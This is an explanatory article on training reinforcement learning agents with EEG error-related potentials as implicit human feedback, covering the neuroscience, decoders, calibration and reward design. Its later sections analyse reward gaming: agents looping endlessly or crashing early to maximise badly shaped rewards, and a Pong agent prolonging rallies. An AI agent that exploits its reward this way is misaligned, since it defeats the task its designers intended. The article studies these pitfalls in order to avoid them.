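# Error-related potentials as human feedback for training reinforcement learning agents

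## What is an error-related potential, and how could it train an agent?

An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity after a person notices an error, whether their own or someone else's. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record it through electrodes on the scalp. Since about 2007, researchers have tried to use the ErrP as feedback for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A person watches the program act, without having to press, click or say anything, and software checks the EEG for an ErrP after each move. If the software detects one, the program treats it as a penalty for that move.

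Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, tried this with a real robot arm. Each of their twelve volunteers wore 16 electrodes and sat two metres from the arm, with a transparent panel in between. The arm could point at thirteen positions on the panel, and only the volunteer knew which one was the target. Every few seconds the arm moved one position left, right, up or down. When it moved away from the target, the volunteer's brain tended to produce an ErrP. The software gave the arm's controller a reward of −1 whenever it detected an ErrP and +1 otherwise.

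The controller began each run of 100 moves by choosing at random. Each time the arm reached the target, it restarted from a new position. Purely random movement would have reached the target about 2.3 times in a run. Guided only by the volunteer's brain signals, the arm reached it about 12.8 times on average, although the software misread roughly a quarter of the moves. Results varied widely between runs. The volunteers kept their hands still, but the task still took effort because they had to judge every move as right or wrong.

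### Agents, policies and rewards

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, in this case the arm's controller. The *state* is the situation in which it chooses: the position at which the arm is pointing. The *actions* are the four moves. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after it acts. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a survey of brain signals as feedback, give the usual definition of the agent's goal, which is to maximise the *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

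G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Iturrate and colleagues set it to 0.4, so the reward two moves after the current one counted for only 16% of its full value.

Their controller used Q-learning, one of the simplest methods. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking a in s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each move it nudges that number towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′:

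Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α was 0.1, and every move's value started at zero. If the system detected an ErrP after the first move of a run, that move's value fell to −0.1, below every other move from the same position. To keep trying alternatives, the controller made only random moves at first and later made them a fifth of the time.

What the agent learns depends on the reward, which somebody has to supply. A programmer can easily write a *sparse reward*, given only for success, but the agent then receives only zeros until it happens to succeed. Adding rewards for progress along the way (*reward shaping*) speeds up learning, but *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as laborious work that takes expert knowledge and "some art". For many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward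 at all, though most people would recognise good behaviour if they saw it.

Human feedback is *explicit* when people give a judgement deliberately, by key, click, rating or speech, and *implicit* when software infers the judgement from a reaction they did not set out to give. An ErrP is implicit feedback by this definition, although Poole and Lee keep "implicit" for social cues such as facial expressions and call brain signals "intrinsic". The practical argument for using ErrPs is that explicit feedback is tiring to give. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) describes generating it continuously while a robot learns as very demanding and tiresome.

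### Learning from clicked preferences

Explicit feedback can be economical, however. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. From these clicked preferences the software fitted a *reward model*, a neural network that assigns a reward to any moment of behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has judged. Write R_A for the model's total reward over clip A and R_B for its total over clip B. The method assumes that a person prefers A with probability

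P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 and 88% if A leads by 2. Only the difference matters, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. Fitting the model means adjusting the network until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because they make mistakes even on easy pairs. The formula comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, also uses it.

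The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's output as its reward. As the agent improves, the person compares new clips of its behavior, and these answers refine the model. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the model captured only part of the goal. For example, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

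On a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with about 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents given the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. The agent trained on human feedback outperformed the one trained on the true reward in the driving game Enduro, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The paid raters took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

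An ErrP, if the software reads it correctly, indicates that a particular move was wrong, whereas a clicked preference only ranks two stretches of behaviour and leaves open whether either was any good. The ErrP follows the move within a fraction of a second, so there is little doubt about which move to penalise. Akinola and colleagues count this among its main attractions, since having to press a button adds a delay.

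But judging moves one at a time cannot rank two moves that both look acceptable. Someone who would rather see the arm approach from the left than from the right may produce no ErrP in either case, because preferring one behaviour is different from noticing a mistake in the other. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them, partly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. An ErrP has the disadvantage of being a score, but it has only two grades, so people don't have to apply a finer scale consistently.

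The two methods also differ in how much people have to watch. The volunteers with the robot arm had to watch every move, because each decoded signal was itself the reward. That is bearable with thirteen positions and four moves. Christiano and colleagues put a reward model between the raters and the agents because the agents needed far more experience than anyone could sit through, and the raters judged less than 1% of it. An engineer could fit a similar model to ErrPs, but the saving in labour would come from the model rather than the brain signal.

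### What the signal looks like and where it comes from

An ErrP is only a few millionths of a volt, and other brain activity obscures it. To make it visible, researchers cut the EEG into *epochs*, short stretches around one event each. They average the epochs that follow errors, average those that follow correct events, and subtract the second average from the first. Waiting for an average is impractical when training an agent, so the software has to classify single epochs, which is much harder.

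The best-known error-related potential occurs when a person makes a mistake in a fast reaction task. According to Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, a negative deflection called the error-related negativity (ERN) begins at the same time as the wrong response and peaks about 80 milliseconds later, over the front and centre of the scalp. A positive deflection follows further back on the head, roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and appears to depend on whether the person is aware of the error.

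When a machine makes the mistake, the peaks come later. In *Errare machinale est*, a review of the first decade of engineering work with ErrPs, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) report a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the machine's move, a larger negative one at about 250 and a still larger positive one at about 320. With the robot arm, the main peaks came later still, with a positive one near 300 milliseconds and a negative one near 500. In *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) collected such timings from the literature to work out which peaks belong to which kind of error, but gave up because even similar tasks had produced different waveforms.

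Researchers agree more about the source. Most evidence points to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Scalp recordings can only suggest a location, but the estimated location is the same whether people err with a hand or a foot, and whether they see, hear or feel the negative feedback. Brain imaging shows more activity there after errors than after correct responses. In monkeys, cells in the same region respond when an expected reward does not arrive.

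Holroyd and Coles proposed a theory of what the signal is for. It starts from dopamine cells in the midbrain. These cells fire when a monkey receives a reward that it did not expect. Once the monkey has learned that a light announces the reward, they fire at the light and no longer at the reward, and if the reward then fails to come, their firing drops at the moment when it was due. Several groups had noticed that this pattern resembles the temporal difference error, a quantity that reinforcement learning programs use to correct their own estimates:

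δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the return that the learner expects from state s. δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. Holroyd and Coles propose that a person's error produces a negative dopamine signal, which travels to the anterior cingulate cortex and releases neurons there from inhibition. The activity of these neurons is the ERN. They also propose that the region uses the signal to learn which of several competing control systems should direct the next movement. They built a computer model on this principle and compared it with people's behaviour and EEG in two tasks. The model accounted for much of the data, though they present it as an abstract model and not as a description of actual circuits.

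If the theory is right, the brain already generates a teaching signal that an engineer can use to train a machine. In the mathematics, however, δ is the difference between an outcome and an expectation, not a reward, so it remains unclear whether an ErrP marks a mistake or merely a surprise.

### Whose error, and who is watching

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues count seven kinds of ErrP in the literature, but acknowledge that some differ only slightly. Four of them come up in most discussions of training machines.

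| Kind of ErrP | What the person notices | Typical experiment | Reported peaks (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Their own slip, as it happens | Pressing the right key under time pressure | Negative near 80 after the key press, positive at 200–500 |
| Feedback | The bad result of their own choice, from a later message | Pressing a button when one second seems to have passed, then seeing whether the guess was close | Negative at 230–330 after the message |
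| Interaction | A machine carrying out something other than their command | Steering a cursor that sometimes goes the wrong way | Positive near 200, negative near 250, positive near 320, negative near 450 |
| Observation | A mistake by a person or machine that they do not control | Watching a cursor or robot move towards a target | Cursor: positive near 200, negative near 260, positive near 330. Robot: positive near 300, negative near 400 |

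The observation ErrP matters most for training an agent, because the agent picks its own actions and the trainer only watches. The first evidence for it came from an experiment by van Schie and colleagues in which people watched somebody else do a reaction task. When that person made an error, the observers' brains produced a negative potential much like the one that follows a person's own errors, but it peaked 252 milliseconds after the response instead of about 80.

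The setup that best suits agent training, in which a person only watches the agent, also gives the weakest signal. ErrPs tend to be smaller when people only monitor a device than when they control it, and Chavarriaga and colleagues add that the signal varies with attention and with how much people care about the task. Akinola and colleagues cite earlier work in which observation ErrPs were harder to decode than the other kinds.

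### From undoing errors to teaching with them

Psychologists described the ERN in the early 1990s. About a decade later, it drew the interest of engineers building brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a device. These systems often misread their users, and an ErrP straight after a command could reveal the misreading. In one experiment described in the review by Chavarriaga and colleagues, two people moved a cursor by imagining movements, and the software put the cursor back whenever it detected an ErrP. The share of wrong commands fell from about 30% to below 9%. But the interface did not learn from these corrections, so it could repeat the same mistake.

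*To Err Is Human* (Chavarriaga, Ferrez and Millán, 2007) used ErrPs to update an agent's policy. Three men watched a cursor that they could not control, which moved towards its target 80% of the time. For each target, the software kept a probability of moving left or right. A detected ErrP lowered the probability of the move the cursor had just made, and the absence of one raised it. These changes were largest when the two moves were equally likely and shrank as the policy became more certain. After about 40 moves, the software had learned to favour moves towards the target. The learning was done offline, from recordings, so it did not affect the cursor the men saw. A follow-up, *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Chavarriaga and Millán, 2010), described the user as a critic of an autonomous system and reported that the signals stayed stable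 over periods from 50 to more than 600 days.

Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez applied the idea to robots the same year, in *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (2010). They considered tasks whose reward is so hard to program that a user would have to type it in after every trial. Instead of typed rewards, they used EEG recorded while the user watched the robot. They reported that they could distinguish different levels of error from single trials, which would make the signal more informative than a plain right or wrong.

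In the experiment with the arm and the panel, five years later, the machine that people watched was also the one that learned. The purpose was medical. A conventional brain-controlled prosthesis requires its user to produce a signal for every detail of a movement, but here the device worked out the movements and the user only had to assess them. The decoder had been trained with targets at the top and bottom of the panel, yet the arm learned to reach targets at the left and right almost as often, 12.5 times per run. Iturrate and colleagues left open whether the approach would scale to more complex tasks. The field has stayed small since then. A 2026 mini review, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found 13 studies that met its criteria, spread over nine years and all from laboratories.

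## How is an error signal read from one moment of EEG?

A *decoder* is a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that scores how likely each new epoch is to contain an ErrP.

### Why one epoch is hard to read

Suppose, for illustration, that an ErrP peaks at 5 microvolts while the rest of the EEG varies by about 20. In one epoch, a random swing can easily hide the ErrP or imitate it. But the ErrP comes at roughly the same time after each error, while the background activity differs from epoch to epoch, so averaging N epochs preserves the ErrP's size and shrinks the noise by a factor of √N. With 100 epochs, the noise falls to about 2 microvolts and the peak is clearly visible.

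Published waveforms look clean because they are averages of many epochs. *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors* averages recordings from 32 people over several days of training. Epochs with and without errors differ clearly in two windows, from 0 to about 300 milliseconds after the error begins and from about 340 to 520 milliseconds. Single epochs are much messier. Their peaks come a little earlier or later each time, and Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues point out that the later positive deflection may be missing from some error trials. They also warn against assuming that every peak in an averaged waveform reflects error processing. Whether a peak does so hardly matters for a decoder, which can use any difference between the two kinds of epoch that recurs often enough.

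A decoder cannot average over repeats, but one epoch contains recordings from several electrodes at many points in time. Most of the work in building a decoder goes into combining these recordings well.

### From the agent's move to a clean epoch

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes a complete decoder of this kind. Volunteers watched a program make a move every 1.5 seconds in three simple games. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right towards a target no more than three blocks away. In Catch, a cart has to get under a falling egg. In Maze, the player crosses a 10-by-10 grid with walls to reach a fixed target.

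Decoding an error signal first requires the exact time of each move. Xu and colleagues had the game send every move to the recording program, which stamped the time on the EEG. If the stamps were 100 milliseconds early on one move and 100 milliseconds late on the next, the peaks would appear at different times relative to the stamps, making the signal much harder to decode.

In a grid game the piece jumps from one square to the next, so the moment of an error is clear. A robot arm in continuous motion may drift off course gradually, and the person may take a while to notice. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) had twelve people watch movements and press a button to report incorrect ones, then aligned the error epochs to the button press as the best available sign of when the person became aware of the error. But a button press is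 explicit feedback, which the ErrP was supposed to replace. Also, because only the reported errors are aligned to a press, a decoder trained on these epochs could partly be detecting a hand movement.

Xu and colleagues then filtered the signal, keeping frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz. This removes most slow drift, such as that caused by sweat, as well as mains hum and much of the muscle activity. It keeps the known effects of an error on brain rhythms. According to *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, activity at 4 to 8 Hz rises after an error and activity at 12 to 30 Hz then falls. Faster activity may also carry information. In *Cortical Topography of Error-Related High-Frequency Potentials During Erroneous Control*, Wilson, Sarma and colleagues (2019) studied error-related activity at 70 to 100 Hz in three people with electrodes directly on the brain's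 surface. Very little of this activity gets through the skull, so a scalp decoder probably loses little by discarding it.

The software then cuts out an 800-millisecond epoch and subtracts the average voltage of the 200 milliseconds before the move. This baseline correction keeps slow drift from being mistaken for a response. *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* uses the same baseline and reports peaks at 200, 252 and 348 milliseconds, well within an epoch of this length. The next move comes only after 1.5 seconds, so the two responses do not overlap.

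Blinks and eye movements still interfere with the reading because they produce far larger voltages than an ErrP. In the study with the button press, the researchers used independent component analysis, which splits a recording into statistically separate sources, and then removed by hand the sources that came from eyes and muscles. Nobody can do that by hand in the time between an agent's action and its reward. Xu and colleagues list no such step and rely on spatial filtering to suppress interference.

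### Combining the electrodes

A *spatial filter* is a weighted sum of the electrodes. If x₁(t), x₂(t) and so on are the voltages at each electrode at time t, the filter produces a single new signal:

y(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t)

A blink, for example, is strong at the forehead and weaker at the top of the head, so weights with opposite signs can largely cancel it. Xu and colleagues used a method called xDAWN, which chooses the weights from the training data. It looks for those that make the average response as large as possible relative to everything else in the recording:

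ratio = power of the average response in y / total power of y

The software usually keeps several such filters. It also averages all training epochs that followed errors and, separately, all that followed correct moves, and stores each average as the *prototype* for its class.

To give the decoder a compact description of each epoch, Xu and colleagues used a *covariance matrix*, a table that shows how strongly each pair of signals rises and falls together. Shuffling the time points in an epoch wouldn't change this table, so on its own it contains no information about timing. The software therefore combines the epoch with the prototypes, so that the table also shows how closely the epoch follows the typical response to an error and the typical response to a correct move.

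*Riemannian geometry*, the mathematics of curved spaces, offers a better way to compare covariance matrices than subtraction. The simplest case is a single electrode, whose covariance matrix is one number, the variance of its signal. Suppose this variance is 1 in one epoch, 10 in another and 100 in a third. By subtraction, the second gap is ten times the first, even though the variance grows by the same factor each time. On a logarithmic scale, the values become 0, 1 and 2, which are equally spaced. Xu and colleagues did the equivalent for whole matrices by mapping each one onto a flat *tangent space*, where a straight-line rule can separate the classes, and writing it out as a list of numbers.

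They also dropped the less useful electrodes one at a time and rescaled each list to a common size. An elastic net, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, then turned the list into a score. Without the penalty, the classifier would fit the noise, because there are many more features than training examples. Each person watched each game for less than 15 minutes at one move every 1.5 seconds, which gives at most 600 epochs, and only some of those followed an error.

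### A neural network instead

EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, replaces most of these steps with layers trained together. Its input is a grid of numbers with one row per electrode and one column per time point. The first layer slides a set of short patterns along each row. These patterns act as frequency filters, and training determines which frequencies they pass. For each pattern, the next layer learns a separate set of electrode weights, which form a spatial filter suited to that frequency range. Another layer detects patterns over time in the combined signals. The output layer converts the result into a probability that the epoch contains an ErrP.

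During training, the software compares these probabilities with the labels and adjusts all the layers at once to reduce the errors, so nobody has to choose a method for computing the spatial filters or decide that covariance is the right summary. The network has only a few thousand adjustable weights, very few for deep learning, because EEG datasets are small. However, it is harder to find out which features of the signal the network relies on. If these include eye movements or something else specific to the training task, it may fail when the task changes. Like the xDAWN decoder, EEGNet still needs accurate time stamps, well-chosen epochs and labelled examples.

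In *Interactive reinforcement learning and error-related potential classification for implicit feedback*, Choo and Nam (2022) test both conventional and deep-learning classifiers on a public dataset. Both kinds can have more than two classes. New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* describes a deep-learning decoder from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and Microsoft Research Asia that separates reactions to a wrong goal from reactions to an unexpected step.

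### Choosing the threshold

With two classes, the decoder flags a move as wrong when its score exceeds a threshold, which someone must choose. Lowering the threshold raises both the *sensitivity*, which is the share of wrong moves that the decoder flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of right moves that it flags by mistake.

To compare decoders without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the decoder gives a higher score to a random epoch that followed an error than to a random epoch that followed a correct move. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect decoder gives 1.

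Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the training data. Accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare. If an agent makes one wrong move in five, a decoder that never reports an error is right 80% of the time but gives the agent no information to learn from.

### Who labels the training data?

Before using a decoder, researchers must train it on examples of epochs that followed errors and epochs that followed correct moves. They collect these examples during *calibration*. The person watches an agent programmed to make some mistakes, and the researchers label each epoch by whether the move was correct.

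To train the decoder, researchers have to know which moves are right. Xu and colleagues object that earlier studies trained it on the same task the agent was meant to learn, or a very similar one, and so used knowledge that was supposed to be unavailable. If someone can already label every move in the task, a program could give those labels to the agent directly, without EEG. The objection applies less to Iturrate and colleagues, whose robot arm also learned targets not used in calibration, though the arm and panel were the same.

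Another weakness of the labels is that they record whether the move was wrong, not whether the person noticed. If the person looks away during a wrong move, the epoch goes into the training set as an error although it may contain no ErrP. Labels from a button press avoid this because they come from the person, but the person then has to judge the moves explicitly, at least during calibration.

Examples of errors also take time to collect. In most of the experiments that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list, the machine made mistakes in 20% to 50% of trials. At 20%, collecting a hundred examples requires 500 trials, and the person has to pay attention to all of them.

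### New games and new people

Xu and colleagues proposed avoiding this circularity by calibrating the decoder on an easy task where the correct actions are known, then using it on a task where nobody has specified them. Catch suited calibration well because the correct move is always towards the egg. They trained the decoder on Catch and tested it on Maze without retraining.

For comparison, they also trained and tested within each game by tenfold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. The AUCs, averaged over five people, were as follows.

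| Game tested | Decoder trained on the same game | Decoder trained on another game |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.89 | 0.81 (from Catch), 0.69 (from Wobble) |
| Catch | 0.83 | 0.79 (from Maze) |
| Wobble | 0.77 | 0.68 (from Maze) |

The decoder therefore keeps much of its performance when the game changes, but how much depends heavily on the calibration game. Performance on Maze drops by 0.08 when the decoder is calibrated on Catch and by 0.20 when it is calibrated on Wobble. Wobble is the simplest of the three games and gave the weakest results within a single game, so an easy task is not necessarily good for calibration.

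An AUC of 0.81 means that the decoder ranks a random error epoch above a random correct one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It does not support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the ErrPs from Catch capture more than 80% of the variability in those from Maze. All three games also show a small piece moving on a grid at the same pace, so the experiment gives little evidence about transfer from a grid game to, say, a robot.

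*An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence* offers some independent support for a common signal. It reports an EEG error signal shared by a visual task and an auditory task, though it concerns people's own mistakes rather than those of a machine they are watching.

Xu and colleagues argue that error signals are universal because they matter for survival, and that engineers can therefore use them without worrying about individual differences. But their transfer test changed the game and kept the same person, so it did not test transfer between people. Their results also vary a good deal from person to person. The paper's text mentions five volunteers, while its table of accuracies in Maze lists twelve. For the person with the best results, the decoder correctly identified 80% of wrong moves and 85% of right ones. For the person with the worst,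 it identified 60% and 56%, which is not far above guessing.

A proper test of whether a decoder works for new users would train it on everyone except one person and then try it on that person. A generic classifier that worked this way would let a new user start at once. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* (2024) pursues this goal with artificial data, generated to resemble the EEG of many different people. Simulation can supply any number of error examples, with labels that are correct by construction. But it can only reproduce the differences between people that its designers have built in, and real ErrP waveforms vary in ways that nobody has yet catalogued. The problem is smaller for a returning user, given Chavarriaga and Millán's finding that the signals stayed stable for months.

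### How often is an alarm right?

Across the twelve people in Maze, the decoder's average sensitivity was 0.73 and its average false-alarm rate was 0.30. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, so it is not necessarily about 70%.

This is a calculated example, not an experimental result. Suppose the agent makes 100 moves and 20 are wrong. The decoder flags 73% of the wrong moves and 30% of the correct ones, giving 14.6 justified alarms and 24 false ones, so only about 38% of the alarms are justified. If 50 of the moves are wrong, there are 36.5 justified alarms and 15 false ones, so about 71% are justified.

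At the start of training, the agent makes many mistakes, so most alarms are justified. As it improves, a growing share of alarms are false, even with the same decoder and the same person. Once only 5% of moves are wrong, about 11% of alarms are right. The absence of an alarm, however, becomes more reliable. When 20% of moves are wrong, a move that triggers no alarm is correct about 91% of the time. Reliability also varies between people. At the same 20% error rate, about 57% of alarms would be right for the person with the best results and about 25% for the person with the worst.

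### Electrodes inside the skull

Recordings from inside the head show how much of the difficulty comes from recording at the scalp. In *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, Paul Weger and colleagues studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. When the brain-computer interface did not do what the patient intended, high-frequency activity arose in the anterior insula, a region of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain, and spread to the prefrontal cortex.

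*When a brain interface should undo a command* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) describes a study published in *Nature Communications* in November 2026. Ten patients made grasping movements to steer a car in a simple racing game, and sometimes the car changed lanes when they did not want it to. In a later analysis of the recordings, signals from the anterior insula separated unwanted from intended lane changes with a peak accuracy of 93%. For two of the patients, a decoder ran during the game and put the car back in its lane whenever it detected an error. It used the first second of brain activity after each lane change. With its threshold set to keep false alarms low, it caught about 75% of the errors and flagged about 5% of the correct lane changes.

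The sensitivity is almost the same as in Maze, but the false-alarm rate differs, which has a large effect on the arithmetic.

| Share of moves that are wrong | Alarms that are right: scalp decoder (0.73 and 0.30) | Alarms that are right: implanted electrodes (0.75 and 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 94% |
| 20% | 38% | 79% |
| 5% | 11% | 44% |

The comparison is rough because the figures for implanted electrodes come from only two people. Both were steering the car themselves, so their ErrPs were of the interaction kind, which is usually stronger. The researchers also excluded cases where the car failed to change lanes on command, because they could not tell when the error began. Evidence from other implants supports the same conclusion, however. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025) reports that signals from electrodes in the speech area could identify a speech prosthesis's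 mistakes with up to 86% accuracy. Few people would have brain surgery to train an agent, so for now these results mainly show that a better signal exists than scalp electrodes pick up.

BCI, Decoded also works out when automatic correction does more good than harm. If every action is either right or wrong, and undoing it swaps one for the other, correction helps only when the share of wrong actions exceeds

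false-alarm rate / (sensitivity + false-alarm rate)

With the implanted electrodes, this is about 6%. With the scalp decoder from Maze it would be 29%, so an agent that was wrong on one move in five would do better without the corrections. False alarms do less harm in training, because the agent can repeat a move and collect more decoder outputs for it, much as a researcher averages epochs.

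## How is a decoded error turned into a reward?

The simplest design subtracts a fixed penalty c whenever the decoder reports an ErrP:

reward = task reward − c, if the decoder reports an ErrP

reward = task reward, otherwise

Xu and colleagues call the method *full access* when the person watches every move the agent makes in training. Iturrate and colleagues' robot arm had no task reward. It received −1 for a move decoded as an error and +1 for any other move, which is equivalent to a bonus of 1 for every move and a penalty of 2 for each decoded error.

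### How many views it takes

Write s for the decoder's sensitivity and f for its false-alarm rate. A wrong move then costs the agent cs on average and a right move costs cf, so right moves come out ahead by

c(s − f)

If the decoder performs at chance, s equals f and the gap is zero. As long as s is larger than f, correct actions receive a higher reward on average than wrong ones, however noisy the individual decoder outputs are. With the average rates from Maze, s = 0.73 and f = 0.30, the gap is 0.43c.

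The agent needs several views of a move before this average means much. Suppose it tries one wrong move and one right move n times each. Every penalty is either c or nothing, so the difference between the two average penalties has a standard error of

c √( [s(1 − s) + f(1 − f)] / n )

With the Maze rates, the standard error is about 0.64c / √n. The gap of 0.43c equals two standard errors when n is about nine, and by then the wrong move will have collected more penalties than the right one about 96% of the time. The number of views needed ranges from three for the person whose signals were easiest to read to about 76 for the person whose signals were hardest to read. A larger penalty doesn't reduce these numbers, because c multiplies both the gap and the standard error. It only gives the person's verdicts more weight relative to the task's own reward.

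Q-learning does this averaging as it learns. With the learning rate of 0.1 used for the robot arm, the value of a move is a running average about as steady as a plain average of 19 views.

The calculation assumes that the decoder's mistakes are independent from one view to the next. If the decoder misses a particular wrong move every time, say because the person never notices it, the agent can repeat the move a thousand times without being penalized. More generally, repetition brings the average closer to the decoder's detection rate for that move, which may be far from 0.73. If that rate is below 0.30, the wrong move will end up looking better than a typical right one.

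Some wrong moves are probably harder to decode than others, whoever is watching. Xu and colleagues calculated how accurately the decoder classified each wrong move in Maze for each of twelve people. For the average person, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across moves. Chance alone could explain that if people saw each move only two or three times. But averaging over twelve people should cancel most of the chance differences and leave a spread of about 0.08, and the actual spread was 0.13. The decoder was right 77% of the time when the agent moved to a wrong square and 72% of the time when the agent wrongly stayed where it was, a small difference that more viewings would not remove.

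Even if the decoder's mistakes are independent, showing a person every move nine times takes a long time. The Maze recordings contained 71 different wrong moves, counting the same move from two squares as two. At one move every 1.5 seconds, showing each wrong move nine times would take 16 minutes, not counting the right moves.

### Rewards from the decoder's probability

A yes-or-no verdict throws away the decoder's confidence. An ErrP probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99 lead to the same penalty. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, use the probability p itself and combine it with rewards for success and penalties for collisions:

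reward from the EEG = 1 − p

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, centre it and give it a weight α:

reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

When the decoder gives even odds of an error (p = 0.5), the centred version adds nothing to the reward. The weight α needs tuning; a simulated robot arm succeeded most often at α = 0.3 and least often at α = 0.5.

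With α at 1, the two formulas differ only by a constant 0.5 per move, and the gap between right and wrong moves is the same. The constant still matters, because an agent that receives something for every move can earn more by making more moves. Take a made-up task in which the goal is ten moves away, pays 10 and ends the episode. Let p average 0.30 after right moves and 0.73 after wrong ones, and let γ be 0.99. The agent can walk straight to the goal, or it can step towards it and back again forever. The expected returns are:

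| Reward per move, added to the task reward | Straight to the goal | Back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for a detected error | 6.3 | −51.4 |
| 1 − p | 15.8 | 48.6 |
| 0.5 − p | 11.0 | −1.4 |

If the reward for each move is 1 − p, where p is the decoded probability of an error, the agent earns the most by never reaching the goal. The person objects to every second move, but even a move that is probably an error earns 0.27 on average, and these small rewards add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

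The same thing happens when people give the rewards themselves. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that human trainers favour positive rewards, so an agent can collect more by going in circles than by finishing the task. They call these loops "positive circuits" and recommend discounting future rewards heavily. This works, but with the robot arm's γ of 0.4, a reward of 10 that arrives on the tenth move is worth less than 0.003 at the start, so the agent depends almost entirely on the person's verdict on each move.

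The reward 1 − p could have done harm in Kim, Shin and Lee's experiment only if the robot could end an episode early by succeeding. Otherwise, every episode lasted the full 1,000 steps, so the constant 1 added the same amount to every policy's total reward and did not change which policy was best.

Centring the reward doesn't fully remove the problem. An agent that found an endless series of moves that nobody objected to would earn 0.2 per move, or 20 in total, which is again more than it gets for going to the goal. Pure penalties can instead give a higher return for ending the episode early than for reaching the goal. False alarms lower the expected return of even a perfect route by 0.30c per move. If c is 5, the expected return is −5.2 for going straight to the goal and about −3.7 for crashing on the first move, assuming a crash ends the episode and carries no extra penalty.

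### Shaping that cannot pay for delay

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential whenever it moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

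[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms in between cancel, however long the route. If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and every policy that starts from s₀ gets that same amount. Suppose a square has a potential of 1, its neighbour has 0 and γ is 0.9. Stepping from the neighbour onto the square earns 0.9. Stepping back earns −1, or −0.9 after discounting, so the round trip earns nothing. Looping therefore cannot raise the total, although single moves in a loop can still earn something, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

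*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move's shaping reward subtracts the potential that the previous move added. The last move has no successor to do this, so the final potential must be set to zero, even if the episode merely ran out of time. This step is easy to overlook, but skipping it matters less in longer episodes because the leftover potential is discounted at every step. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), with γ at 0.99, at most 4% of the largest potential remains when an episode reaches the limit of 324 steps.

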